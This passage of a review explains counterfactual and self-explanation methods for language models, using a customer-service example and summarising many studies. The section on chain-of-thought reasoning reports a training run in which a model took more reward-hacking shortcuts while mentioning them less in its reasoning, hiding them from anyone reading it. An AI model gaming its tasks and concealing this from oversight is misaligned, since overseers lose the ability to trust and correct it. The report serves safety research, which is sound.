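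Someone who already suspects a fault can choose the edit first and then see what the classifier does. To test a hate-speech classifier for bias, *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to replace the social group in a sentence with other groups. One prompt is written to keep the level of toxicity the same, so the correct label shouldn't change. If the classifier's label does change, the name of the group made the difference.

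Replacing the group named in a text can also change the correct label, because an insult based on a stereotype about one group may make no sense when aimed at another. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) therefore had annotators judge whether the text was still hate speech after each replacement.

The same approach can measure the effect of a whole topic. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten one aspect, for example by turning praise for the service into criticism. The change in the classifier's output shows how much the comments about service affect it for that review, which is useful to know even if the label stays the same. A language model can write the edits more cheaply than people can, but it may also change what the review says about the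 food, and the change in output would then no longer measure the effect of service alone.

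## Counterfactuals for models that generate text

To check a counterfactual for a text classifier, you run the edited text once and look at the label. This doesn't work for a language model that writes whole passages. Suppose the shop starts using one to answer customers. When a customer writes, "My phone came late and broken", the model offers a refund in 27% of its replies and a replacement in 73%, and the wording varies from run to run.

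A model replies to a customer's message by offering a refund. A manager deletes the word "late" from the message and runs the model again, and this time the reply offers a replacement. He learns very little from this, because rerunning the original message would probably also have produced a replacement offer. He also can't check whether a label changed, as he could with a classifier. Any two replies differ in some way, so he has to say which difference he cares about.

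He might want to know what in the message makes refund offers more common, or what the model would have offered this customer in this same run if she had left out the word "late". These questions need different methods.

### Counting over many runs

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, answer the question about how common an output is. They give four reasons why older counterfactual methods don't carry over, with a fairly simple answer to each:

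1. The output is a whole text instead of a decision. They add a classifier that scores each output for one property, such as toxicity.
2. Most older methods treat the input as a set of features and ignore word order. Theirs works on whatever pieces of the prompt the user chooses, such as words, sentences or entire documents.
3. Someone has to decide what replaces a removed piece. They mostly use underscores, which signal to the model that something is missing.
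4. The same prompt can give a different output each time. They run every prompt several times and combine the scores.

A prompt-counterfactual is a set of pieces that, when masked, move the combined score across a threshold, provided that no smaller part of the set would do the same. Suppose masking "late" lowers the shop's share of refund offers from 27% to 15%. "Late" is an explanation if the manager sets the threshold at 20%, but not if he sets it at 10%.

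Goethals and colleagues show the same thing with GPT-2, which they ran 100 times on the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories had negative sentiment, but some were positive. When "horrible" was removed from the prompt, the average sentiment rose above zero, so the word explains the negative average. Many of the stories were still negative, though, so someone who wanted negative stories to be very rare would have needed another explanation.

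The search resembles the word-removal search for classifiers, with repeated runs at each step:

1. Run the prompt several times, and stop if its score doesn't exceed the threshold.
2. Mask each piece in turn and run each masked prompt the same number of times.
3. Report every piece whose masking brings the score below the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the remaining pieces, smallest first.

The program stops after five explanations or 60 seconds. With ten runs per prompt, a ten-word headline takes 110 runs before the program tries any combinations.

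Goethals and colleagues believe they are the first to apply counterfactual explanations to full text outputs, but *CELL your Model* (2024) had already described editing prompts to get a contrasting response from a language model, under the name "contrastive explanations".

### Politics, toxicity and sentiment

The three case studies used Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller OLMo 2 1B. In the first, the models wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" lowered this to 3 for Llama, and masking "Trump" lowered it to 0 for OLMo. Masking "to" also lowered OLMo's count, to 1. This is odd because "to" has no political content, but the underscore that replaced it may have disrupted the headline.

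With only ten runs, chance alone can produce a false explanation. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a word has no effect, the count of right-leaning articles will still fall below the threshold of five in ten about 17% of the time. Testing ten such words gives an 84% chance of at least one false explanation.

The toxicity study ran each prompt 100 times because toxic outputs are rare. One prompt, which ended in "band of merry Trump-", led to toxic output from Llama in 27 runs and from OLMo in 3. The sentiment study used long story prompts and masked whole sentences, and its explanations averaged just over two sentences.

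Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the explanations were useful for choosing or rewriting OLMo's prompts:

| Test | Starting point | Comparison | Guided by explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose new headlines (right-leaning articles) | – | 38.3%, random headlines | 49.8% |
| Replace suspect words with synonyms (right-leaning articles) | 49.8% | – | 31.4% |
| Write new prompts (toxic outputs) | 0.6% | 2.3%, words from the worst prompts | 3.0% |
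| Paraphrase sentences (negative sentiment) | 0.39 | 0.31, random sentences | 0.28 |

The headline test gives the best evidence that the explanations are more than noise. The researchers chose the 100 unseen headlines that contained the most words from a list of 20 that often appeared in explanations. The difference between these and random headlines was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Headlines with those words may also cover different topics, but the synonym test keeps the topic the same, for example by replacing "Netanyahu" with "Israeli prime minister".

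The synonym test has no control in which other words were replaced. The sentiment test suggests that this matters, because paraphrasing random sentences there produced 0.08 of the 0.11 improvement. That comparison was a bit too strict, since the random sentence was also in an explanation in 31.6% of cases. In the toxicity test, the gap between 2.3% and 3.0% could easily be due to chance, given standard deviations of about 15 percentage points over 100 samples of each kind.

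The method also can't explain a model's default behaviour. If the shop's model offered everyone a refund whatever they wrote, masking parts of the message wouldn't change the offer, and the search would find nothing. That result would at least suggest that the cause lies outside the customer's message.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) automates the choice of what to explain. Its program, CHIVE, runs a model on many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour and tests possible explanations by editing the prompts. It produced thousands of explanations for behaviour in real user conversations, where nobody knew the causes in advance.

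### Replaying the same run

The manager's question about one customer's reply is harder because the reply depended partly on chance. To answer it, a program has to change the message while keeping the randomness fixed.

The Gumbel-max trick separates the two. For each token v, the program takes the logit ℓᵥ, adds a random number gᵥ and picks the token with the largest total:

next token = the v with the largest ℓᵥ + gᵥ, where gᵥ = −log(−log uᵥ)

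Each uᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, and gᵥ follows a Gumbel distribution. Picking tokens this way selects each one with exactly its softmax probability. Once the noise is fixed, the logits determine the choice.

Suppose the shop's model has written "We can offer you a" and only two tokens could come next. Deleting "late" from the customer's message lowers the logit of "refund" from 1.0 to 0.3:

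| | replacement | refund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2.0 | 1.0 | |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.5 | |
| Original total | 2.1 | 2.5 | refund |
| Logits without "late" | 2.0 | 0.3 | |
| Total with the same noise | 2.1 | 1.8 | replacement |

This customer would have got a replacement with the same noise, but with fresh noise the model would still offer a refund about 15% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e¹·⁷) ≈ 0.15.

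In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues built a sampler that stores the state of the random number generator at every token, so that it can recreate the noise later. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough, because if the program feeds part of the old answer back to the model and continues from there, the random draws no longer line up with the same tokens.

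In one example, a model generates a statement that its favourite colour is blue, followed by "It is the color of the sea." If you change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with new random noise, you might get "Thanks for asking." If you reuse the original noise, you get "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the structure of the first answer.

In one real example, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everyone she loves. Chatzi and colleagues renamed her Maeve and regenerated the story with the same random noise. The story stayed the same for two sentences, then began to change, and it ended with Maeve reunited with a lost lover. The name seemed irrelevant, but changing it shifted the model's probabilities enough to alter the ending.

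Replayed text tends to stay close to the original because the Gumbel-max trick has a property called counterfactual stability. Another token can replace the original choice only if the edit raises its probability relative to that of the original token. If token A was chosen when it had a probability of 60% and token B had 40%, it will be chosen again if the edit changes these to 70% and 30%, because A already had the higher total and the change only widens its lead. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens, as is done in practice, can break this guarantee, but in tests on 2,000 questions the replayed text was still closer to the original than freshly sampled text.

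Replaying also lets researchers compare individuals. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then switched each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. This effect, which the researchers describe as moderate, was not visible in the medians.

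### When nobody stored the noise

Usually, the random noise used to generate a text is no longer available. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore sample noise for each position from the values that would have made the model produce the observed token. They then reuse that noise to generate the counterfactual text.

The shop's example shows what this adds. The model chose "refund", so its noise must have exceeded the noise for "replacement" by more than 1.0. Without "late", "refund" needs an advantage of more than 1.7. The chance of that is 0.154 in general, but 0.154 / 0.269, or about 57%, if we already know that the advantage was more than 1.0. The manager can therefore get three answers, depending on what he knows and keeps fixed:

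| What he uses | Chance of a refund without "late" |
|---|---|
| The stored noise from this run | 0% |
| Noise inferred from the reply | 57% |
| Fresh noise | 15% |

Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used the method to study changes to the model rather than the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences placed the museum in Rome, and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope. Counting only mentions of Rome would not have revealed these side effects.

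The idea also extends to AI agents, which act on their surroundings as well as write text. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) studied an agent that configures a 5G base station from written instructions. To estimate what a different instruction would have done, they reused the random noise from the agent's original run and used a simulator to infer the random conditions on the network. Their average error for data speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new instruction on the network. But they defined the correct answer as a run with the same random seed, so the test was bound to favour a method that tries to reproduce that run.

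In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer the noise that would have made a model write a student's essay, then reuse that noise to generate a new essay from a prompt that specifies a different score. Multiplying the noise by a larger number keeps the new essay closer to the original. The student's essay never came from a sampler, so the noise is only a convenient way to control similarity and does not reflect how the student wrote it.

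### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that these answers depend on how the program samples its tokens. Two samplers can have the same token probabilities for every prompt and still lead to different answers about what would have happened.

Suppose each sampler draws a whole number from 1 to 100 to decide whether to offer a refund:

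| Sampler | Refund with "late" | Refund without "late" | Refunds that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–27 | 1–15 | 15 of 27 |
| B | 1–27 | 28–42 | 0 of 27 |

Samplers A and B both offer refunds 27% of the time with "late" and 15% without it, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them. They differ when "late" is deleted and the random draw is kept fixed. Sampler A still offers more than half of the refunds it offered with "late", while sampler B offers none of those refunds. In Beckers's own example, the probability that the output would have changed can be anything from 0 to 1.

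Sampler B is contrived, but real samplers differ too. Chatzi and colleagues tried a standard sampler that draws a single random number and goes down the vocabulary, adding up probabilities until it reaches that number. Its replayed texts were less similar to the originals than those produced with the Gumbel-max trick. Both groups that developed the Gumbel method acknowledge that the choice of sampler matters. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly by pointing out that psychologists have long modelled human choices in a similar way.

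Modelling the real sampler exactly is also a problem, because it can make the answer to a counterfactual question depend on irrelevant facts. Beckers imagines a sampler that takes its seed from the time of day. The answer to "What would the model have written for another prompt?" could then change if we added "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday".

His alternative treats each token as truly random, with no hidden noise behind it. The original run shows how the draws came out for the original prompt. It says nothing about how they would have come out for another, because every token in the output depends on the prompt. If x and y are the original prompt and output, and x* and y* are the counterfactual ones, then:

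P(y* would have been the output | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

This method only requires running the new prompt. The shop's answer is 15%, whatever the original reply said. Anyone who can use a model can get this answer, including customers of companies that keep their sampling methods secret.

Beckers adds that a counterfactual explanation needs a small change in the input that makes a large difference to the output, so staying close to the original output is the wrong aim. The Gumbel method favours outputs that stay the same, which makes such changes harder to find. It also adds a bias that isn't needed for stability. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and chooses B. A new prompt changes these to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. B is now impossible, and fresh sampling gives A 40% of the time, but the Gumbel method gives it 35% of the time.

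For people who do want stability, Beckers proposes ruling out the unwanted outputs directly and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A different rule could keep only outputs that differ greatly from the original, which would suit counterfactual explanations better, but he has not yet tested that rule.

The objection shows that a language model's probabilities alone don't determine what a particular run would have produced. It has less force when a program actually uses the Gumbel-max trick and stores its noise. The shop could then correctly say that its software, given the stored noise, would have offered a replacement, though this is a fact about the sampler as well as the model. Prompt-counterfactuals avoid the problem because they compare fresh runs.

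### Keeping the meaning instead of the tokens

Replaying the sampling noise can also preserve the chosen token instead of its meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is that it meets a lion, and in that scene option 2 is to face the animal. Replaying the noise makes the token "2" more likely, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear raises the estimated chance that it would have recklessly faced the lion.

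The method first assigns a meaning to the original action, here "cautious". It then estimates how likely each meaning would be in the new scene, given the meaning of the original action, and converts these estimates into probabilities for each action. Suppose the agent would normally pick options 1, 2 and 3 in the lion scene with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If having hidden from the bear raises the probability of caution from 0.6 to 0.9, the probabilities become 0.45 each for options 1 and 3, and 0.1 for option 2.

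This describes what the agent would have done if it had kept the same tendency, as far as the new situation allowed. The method needs only samples of the model's output, though possibly many. Someone also has to choose the meanings, or have another language model propose them.

Pona and colleagues tested their method on 250 biographies by GPT2-XL, after altering the model to write about women instead of men. The person's most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% when they replayed the tokens' noise. In another test, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment. The main emotion of the continuation changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token replay. When another language model chose the categories, the figures were 27% and 54%.

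These results show that the method preserves the meaning it is designed to preserve, but not that the model would have preserved it. If changing the gender in a biography also turns surgeons into nurses, a person checking the model for bias needs to know, and a method that holds the profession fixed would hide that change. Beckers's objection seems to apply here too, because the method still has to assume how chance in the original run carries over to the new one, even though the assumption is now about meanings.

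## When a language model explains its own answer

So far, a person or a separate program has found the explanation. A language model can also explain its own output in words, and researchers call the result a self-explanation. Suppose the shop replaces its four-word classifier with a language model, which also sends "My phone came late and broken" to Returns. The manager can now ask for each type of explanation directly:

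| Type | Request to the model | What a tester has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-fact | Why did you choose Returns? | Whether the stated reason led to the label |
| Contrastive | Why did you choose Returns and not Delivery? | Whether the stated reason separated the two labels |
| Counterfactual | Change the message so that you would have chosen Delivery. | Whether the new message gets the label Delivery |

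The model might give "The phone is damaged" as a plain-fact explanation, "Damage matters more than a delay" as a contrastive one, and "My phone came late" as a counterfactual one. All three are plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

The counterfactual is the easiest to check because the manager can paste "My phone came late" into a fresh conversation, ask for a label and see whether it is Delivery. The old conversation still contains the model's first label and its claim about the edit, and either could influence the new label.

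The other two answers don't include an input to test. "Damage matters more than a delay" suggests, but doesn't state, that deleting "broken" would change the label. If the manager deletes the word and the label stays the same, the manager may have misread the answer rather than found an error in it.

"Where is my parcel?" would also pass the test, but it doesn't explain why the first message went to Returns. The edit also has to be minimal, which is hard to check in ordinary text because there are too many possible edits to try.

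### Testing every possible edit

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using small tables of data put into words. Each table contains every combination of a few features:

- **Income:** age and education for 1,920 people, with the question of whether each earns more than $50,000
- **House prices:** area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors for 1,600 houses, with the question of whether each costs more than $1.5 million
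- **Heart disease:** age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol for 1,936 patients, with the question of whether each has the disease

Seven language models each answered the question for every row. With all the answers recorded, researchers could look up whether an edit would change a model's answer and find the nearest edit that would. The answers didn't have to be true of real people or houses.

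They measured distance as the average change in the features, each divided by its range:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. The excess distance is how much further the model's edit goes than the nearest valid one.

Suppose the shop uses its model to decide whether a refund between £0 and £100 needs a manager's approval. The model outputs yes for £60, and trying every whole-pound amount shows that it outputs no for £45 or less. If the model gives £5 as its counterfactual, the edit is valid but has an excess distance of 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. If it gives £55, the edit is small but invalid, because the output is still yes.

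The seven models tended to make the first mistake when the request was for any change that would alter their answer. They tended to make the second when it was for the smallest such change, even though this request also explained the distance formula. These are the averages across the models:

| Data | Change requested | Valid edits | Excess distance, valid edits only | Nearest valid edit found |
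|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across all three tables, the models found a nearest valid edit 2.9% of the time with the first request and 14.9% with the second. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, in 46% of cases it proposed the largest house in the data, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That edit is valid but uninformative, because people already know that a huge house is expensive.

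The excess distances for the second request are misleadingly low because they leave out the invalid edits, and a very small edit only works if the original is already close to the point where the answer changes.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording, so unstable answers weren't the main problem. The three reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, picked the nearest of four rows at least 98% of the time but still failed at the main task, so measuring distance wasn't the main problem for them either.

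The models seemed to have more trouble predicting their own answers. The researchers read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while looking for edits. The distance calculations were correct, but the reasoning described the decision as some other model's and never addressed what DeepSeek-R1 itself would answer. Telling the model to imagine receiving the edited data in a new conversation raised its validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

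The researchers point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would say in another conversation. A simpler remedy might be to let the model test its edits and revise them, as iFlip does with a separate classifier. The resulting counterfactual would come from a search instead of the model's knowledge of itself, but it would still serve someone who only wants an edit that works.

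### Larger models and ordinary text

Results on ordinary text look much better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on an inference task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Each model labelled a text, edited it to get the opposite label and then labelled the edited version.

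The correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87. On average, each doubling in size added 11.9 percentage points to the flip rate. The table shows the flip rates for a plain request and for a "reasons first" request, in which the model lists the words behind its label and then edits only those words:

| Model | Reviews, plain | Reviews, reasons first | Inference, plain | Inference, reasons first |
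|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 3.5% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 46.2% | 20.7% | 24.8% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 93.5% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 89.4% | 87.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 11.6% | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 28.6% | 55.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 82.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% |
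| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

With the plain request, Llama's results on reviews plateaued between 8 and 70 billion parameters, rising only 2.5 points. That increase in size is about three doublings, which would add roughly 37 points at the average gain per doubling.

Small edits don't explain why the smallest models failed. With the plain request, Llama 1B changed about half of each review, yet its label flipped only 3% of the time. It may have written poor edits or given most reviews the same label whatever they said, and the flip rate alone can't show which.

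People had already marked the passages that supported each label, so the researchers could measure what share of a model's edits fell inside them. This share also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78. On film reviews, the average across the different requests rose from 30% for the smallest Qwen model to 59% for the largest.

Listing reasons first usually kept the edits closer to the original and to the human evidence. The researchers also conclude that it makes the edits less faithful, but their numbers are mixed. Its average flip rate was lower than the 65% for a third kind of request, which kept the model's first answer in the conversation. Compared with the plain request, it raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 cases and lowered it in 9, and the averages were almost equal, at 63% and 62%. For the three largest Qwen models, it lowered the flip rate on both tasks, by as much as 11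 points.

### Why size mattered in only one study

Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. For example, when asked for the smallest change, Llama 3.3 70B produced fewer valid edits than the much smaller Gemma 2 27B on all three tables.

The two studies found different results partly because they tested models of different sizes. In Mayne and colleagues' tests on tables, all the models of known size had at least 27 billion parameters. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen's flip rate for the plain request rose by only two points on reviews and fell by one on inference. Most of the strong correlation with size therefore comes from models much smaller than theirs.

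The inputs also matter. Changing "dull" to "engaging" makes a film review more positive for almost any competent reader, so a model can flip its own label by knowing English. That knowledge isn't enough to find the cholesterol level at which its own answer about heart disease will change. The plain request for film reviews asked for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicted, and didn't say that the model was explaining itself.

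Neither study tested each model's edits on a different model of similar ability, which would be a useful control. If the edits flipped the other model's labels just as often, the high flip rates would show skill at editing rather than self-knowledge.

Finally, the text study measured how close each edit was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. If the shop's model proposed "My phone came late but in perfect condition", the edit would be fairly close and probably valid, even though "My phone came late" might have been enough. Many of the edits behind the high flip rates on text could therefore have been larger than necessary.

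The results are compatible. Larger models more often write edits that change their own labels, but that doesn't mean they can find the smallest edit that would. Both studies used models well behind today's best, so the percentages may be out of date. A current model could probably edit film reviews so that its label changes. Finding the smallest change on the tables would be a harder test of progress, since no model tested on them did so more than 32% of the time.

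### Asking for the important words

A plain-fact self-explanation is easier to test if the model has to name specific words. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B which words mattered most to the labels they gave on three sets of 100 reviews. They masked those words, had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and then had the edited reviews classified.

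On single sentences from film reviews, replacing the word GPT-4o ranked as most important changed the label 62% of the time. This rose to 69% when the model first wrote a counterfactual and compared it with the original. When the top five words were replaced in full-length reviews, the figure rose from 68% to 70%. Writing a counterfactual first seems to help a little, but each set had only 100 reviews, so the gains are seven and two extra label changes.

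The test included no comparison with random words, which matters because the model could put anything in the gaps. In the shop's original classifier, "phone" favours neither Returns nor Delivery, but replacing it with "invoice" sends the message to Billing, so "phone" would pass the test as an important word.

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, studied free-text reasons by comparing them with a separate classifier that gives each word a score, much like the shop's. DeepSeek-R1 labelled more than 100,000 texts and gave its reasons. For each text, Patil found the five words that most supported the word-score classifier's label and the five that counted most against it, then measured how many of them DeepSeek-R1's reasons mentioned:

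| Texts | Supporting words, model right | Supporting words, model wrong | Opposing words, model right | Opposing words, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of things to categorise | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its reasons contained fewer supporting words and more opposing ones. Patil takes this as a sign that the reasons are connected to evidence in the text rather than invented. But it doesn't show that they are faithful. Suppose a language model wrongly sends the shop's message to Delivery because of "late", and gives that as its reason. The shop's old classifier chooses Returns, so "late" counts as an opposing word. A faithful account of the mistake would produce Patil's pattern, but so would an invented story that picked words to fit the wrong label.

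Patil also deleted words from the news articles to see whether those words affected DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without random words and 87.7% without the opposing words. The supporting words evidently had some influence, but accuracy was only 0.6 percentage points lower without them than without random words.

### Predicting the model's next answer

An unfaithful reason might still help people predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), using yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Their 28 participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

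The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Yin and Neubig's user study found a similarly small benefit from attributions. But people's average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped most when they contained a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation included the rule that US programmes provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up about who was guaranteed lunch. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. When a follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, people's accuracy was below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, at 36% without the explanation and 40% with it.

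This limit comes from the question as much as from the model, because GPT-4 had explained why it gave its first answer, not what would change that answer.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, far more than they helped people. Hong and Roth compared one model's predictions with the participants', and they matched only about 60% of the time, so such models are a poor substitute for people. For both people and language models, step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than a reason the explained model gave after its answer.

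### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Unlike a reason given afterwards, step-by-step reasoning, often called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model writes it first. But the model can also rely on something it leaves out of the reasoning.

A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how training can make this worse. In a small experimental run that wasn't part of any production model, training penalised the model for taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and the penalty accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

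During the run, words about such shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have wrongly thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these shares can be combined with the 26% rise, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46.

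In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the silence about shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The run was small, so the percentages may not apply to other models. Still, two models could write equally clear reasoning and differ greatly in how much they left out, depending on their training. Even before the penalty had its effect, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned.

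### Testing "why not Delivery?"

None of these studies tested contrastive self-explanations by asking a model why it gave one answer rather than another. The closest evidence comes from Paranjape and colleagues, who swapped the answers in contrastive sentences. But a separate language model had written those sentences to help the answering model choose, not to explain its choice afterwards.

If the shop's language model explains that it chose Returns over Delivery because the phone was broken, the manager can test this directly by running the message many times with and without "broken". If the explanation is right, deleting the word should lower the share of Returns among the runs that give either Returns or Delivery. Deleting a word that the explanation left out should change that share much less.

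The manager should also ask the same question about Billing. If the new model weighs words as the old classifier did, a complete answer should mention "phone" only when the question is about Billing. If the model gives the same reason whichever label the manager names, it is probably just answering "Why Returns?"

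## What each type does for the people who receive it

People may want an explanation to predict what the model will do next, make a better decision with its help, learn to do the task themselves, or change a decision that went against them. An explanation that serves one purpose can be useless for another. "My phone came late" shows a customer how to get a message to Delivery, but someone learning to sort messages by hand would learn more from hearing that "broken" outweighs "late".

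Few of the trials used text classifiers. Most gave people tables of data, such as loan applications, or written stories about decisions.

### Predicting the model

Counterfactuals look well suited to prediction because each one shows a second input along with its output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people and an AI that estimated house prices from ten features. They randomly assigned each person to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual gives one new value for a feature, such as a floor area of 120 square metres, and an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 110 to 140.

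In the first round, people saw the AI's estimates with their group's type of explanation, if any. In the second, they saw only descriptions of houses and guessed what the AI would estimate. The groups' guesses did not differ significantly in accuracy, even between people who had seen counterfactuals and those who had seen no explanation.

This test was hard because people had to remember what they had learned. But the gains were also small in the two trials with language models, by Yin and Neubig and by Hong and Roth, where people could see an explanation while making each prediction.

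*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a more encouraging study of a model that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. In that study, feature importance scores and point counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the model by similar amounts.

### Making better decisions

Someone who uses a model as an adviser needs to know when to follow its advice. A contrastive explanation should help, because it compares the model's choice with another option.

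The house-price trial tested whether explanations improved decisions, though it didn't include contrastive ones. In the first round, people estimated each house's true price after seeing the AI's estimate. Those given interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than those given no explanation, while the other two groups given explanations did not. The differences between the three types of explanation weren't significant, so the trial doesn't show that intervals are better than points, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior.

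In the last round, people chose between the AI's estimate and their own. The interval group chose the AI's estimate more often than the group without explanations. This was usually sensible, since people made larger errors when they relied on their own estimates. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the explanations did not significantly change how often people chose the AI's estimate.

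Following the AI more often helps only when the AI is right. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. They asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Their analysis covered 628 people in five randomly assigned groups.

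People who got plain-fact explanations chose correctly 58% of the time, and two of the groups with contrastive explanations scored 56% and 57%, compared with 31% for people without AI. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions without it. Contrastive explanations did not reduce this harm. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time with plain-fact explanations and 54% to 59% with contrastive ones.

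The study's design may have made the contrastive explanations look worse than they are. Whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so the comparison made the wrong suggestion look good. Buçinca and colleagues cite a fact-checking study, one of the few with text, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it presented evidence both for and against each claim. An ordinary contrastive explanation gives reasons only for the fact over the foil.

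### Learning the task

The same trial gives the best evidence for contrastive explanations, because its main purpose was to test whether people learned to choose exercises on their own. Each person did five tasks without AI, then 14 with their group's form of help, then five more without AI.

One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggests pilates. The plain-fact explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

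To find a foil, the researchers trained a model on the choices of earlier participants and used it to predict the wrong answer people were most likely to give. They then subtracted the foil's score from the fact's on each feature and kept the features whose scores differed. The same subtraction produces contrastive attributions for text. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn the result into prose.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without AI |
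|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Plain-fact explanation | 39% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| Contrastive, the person's own first answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, predicted answer as foil | 47% |

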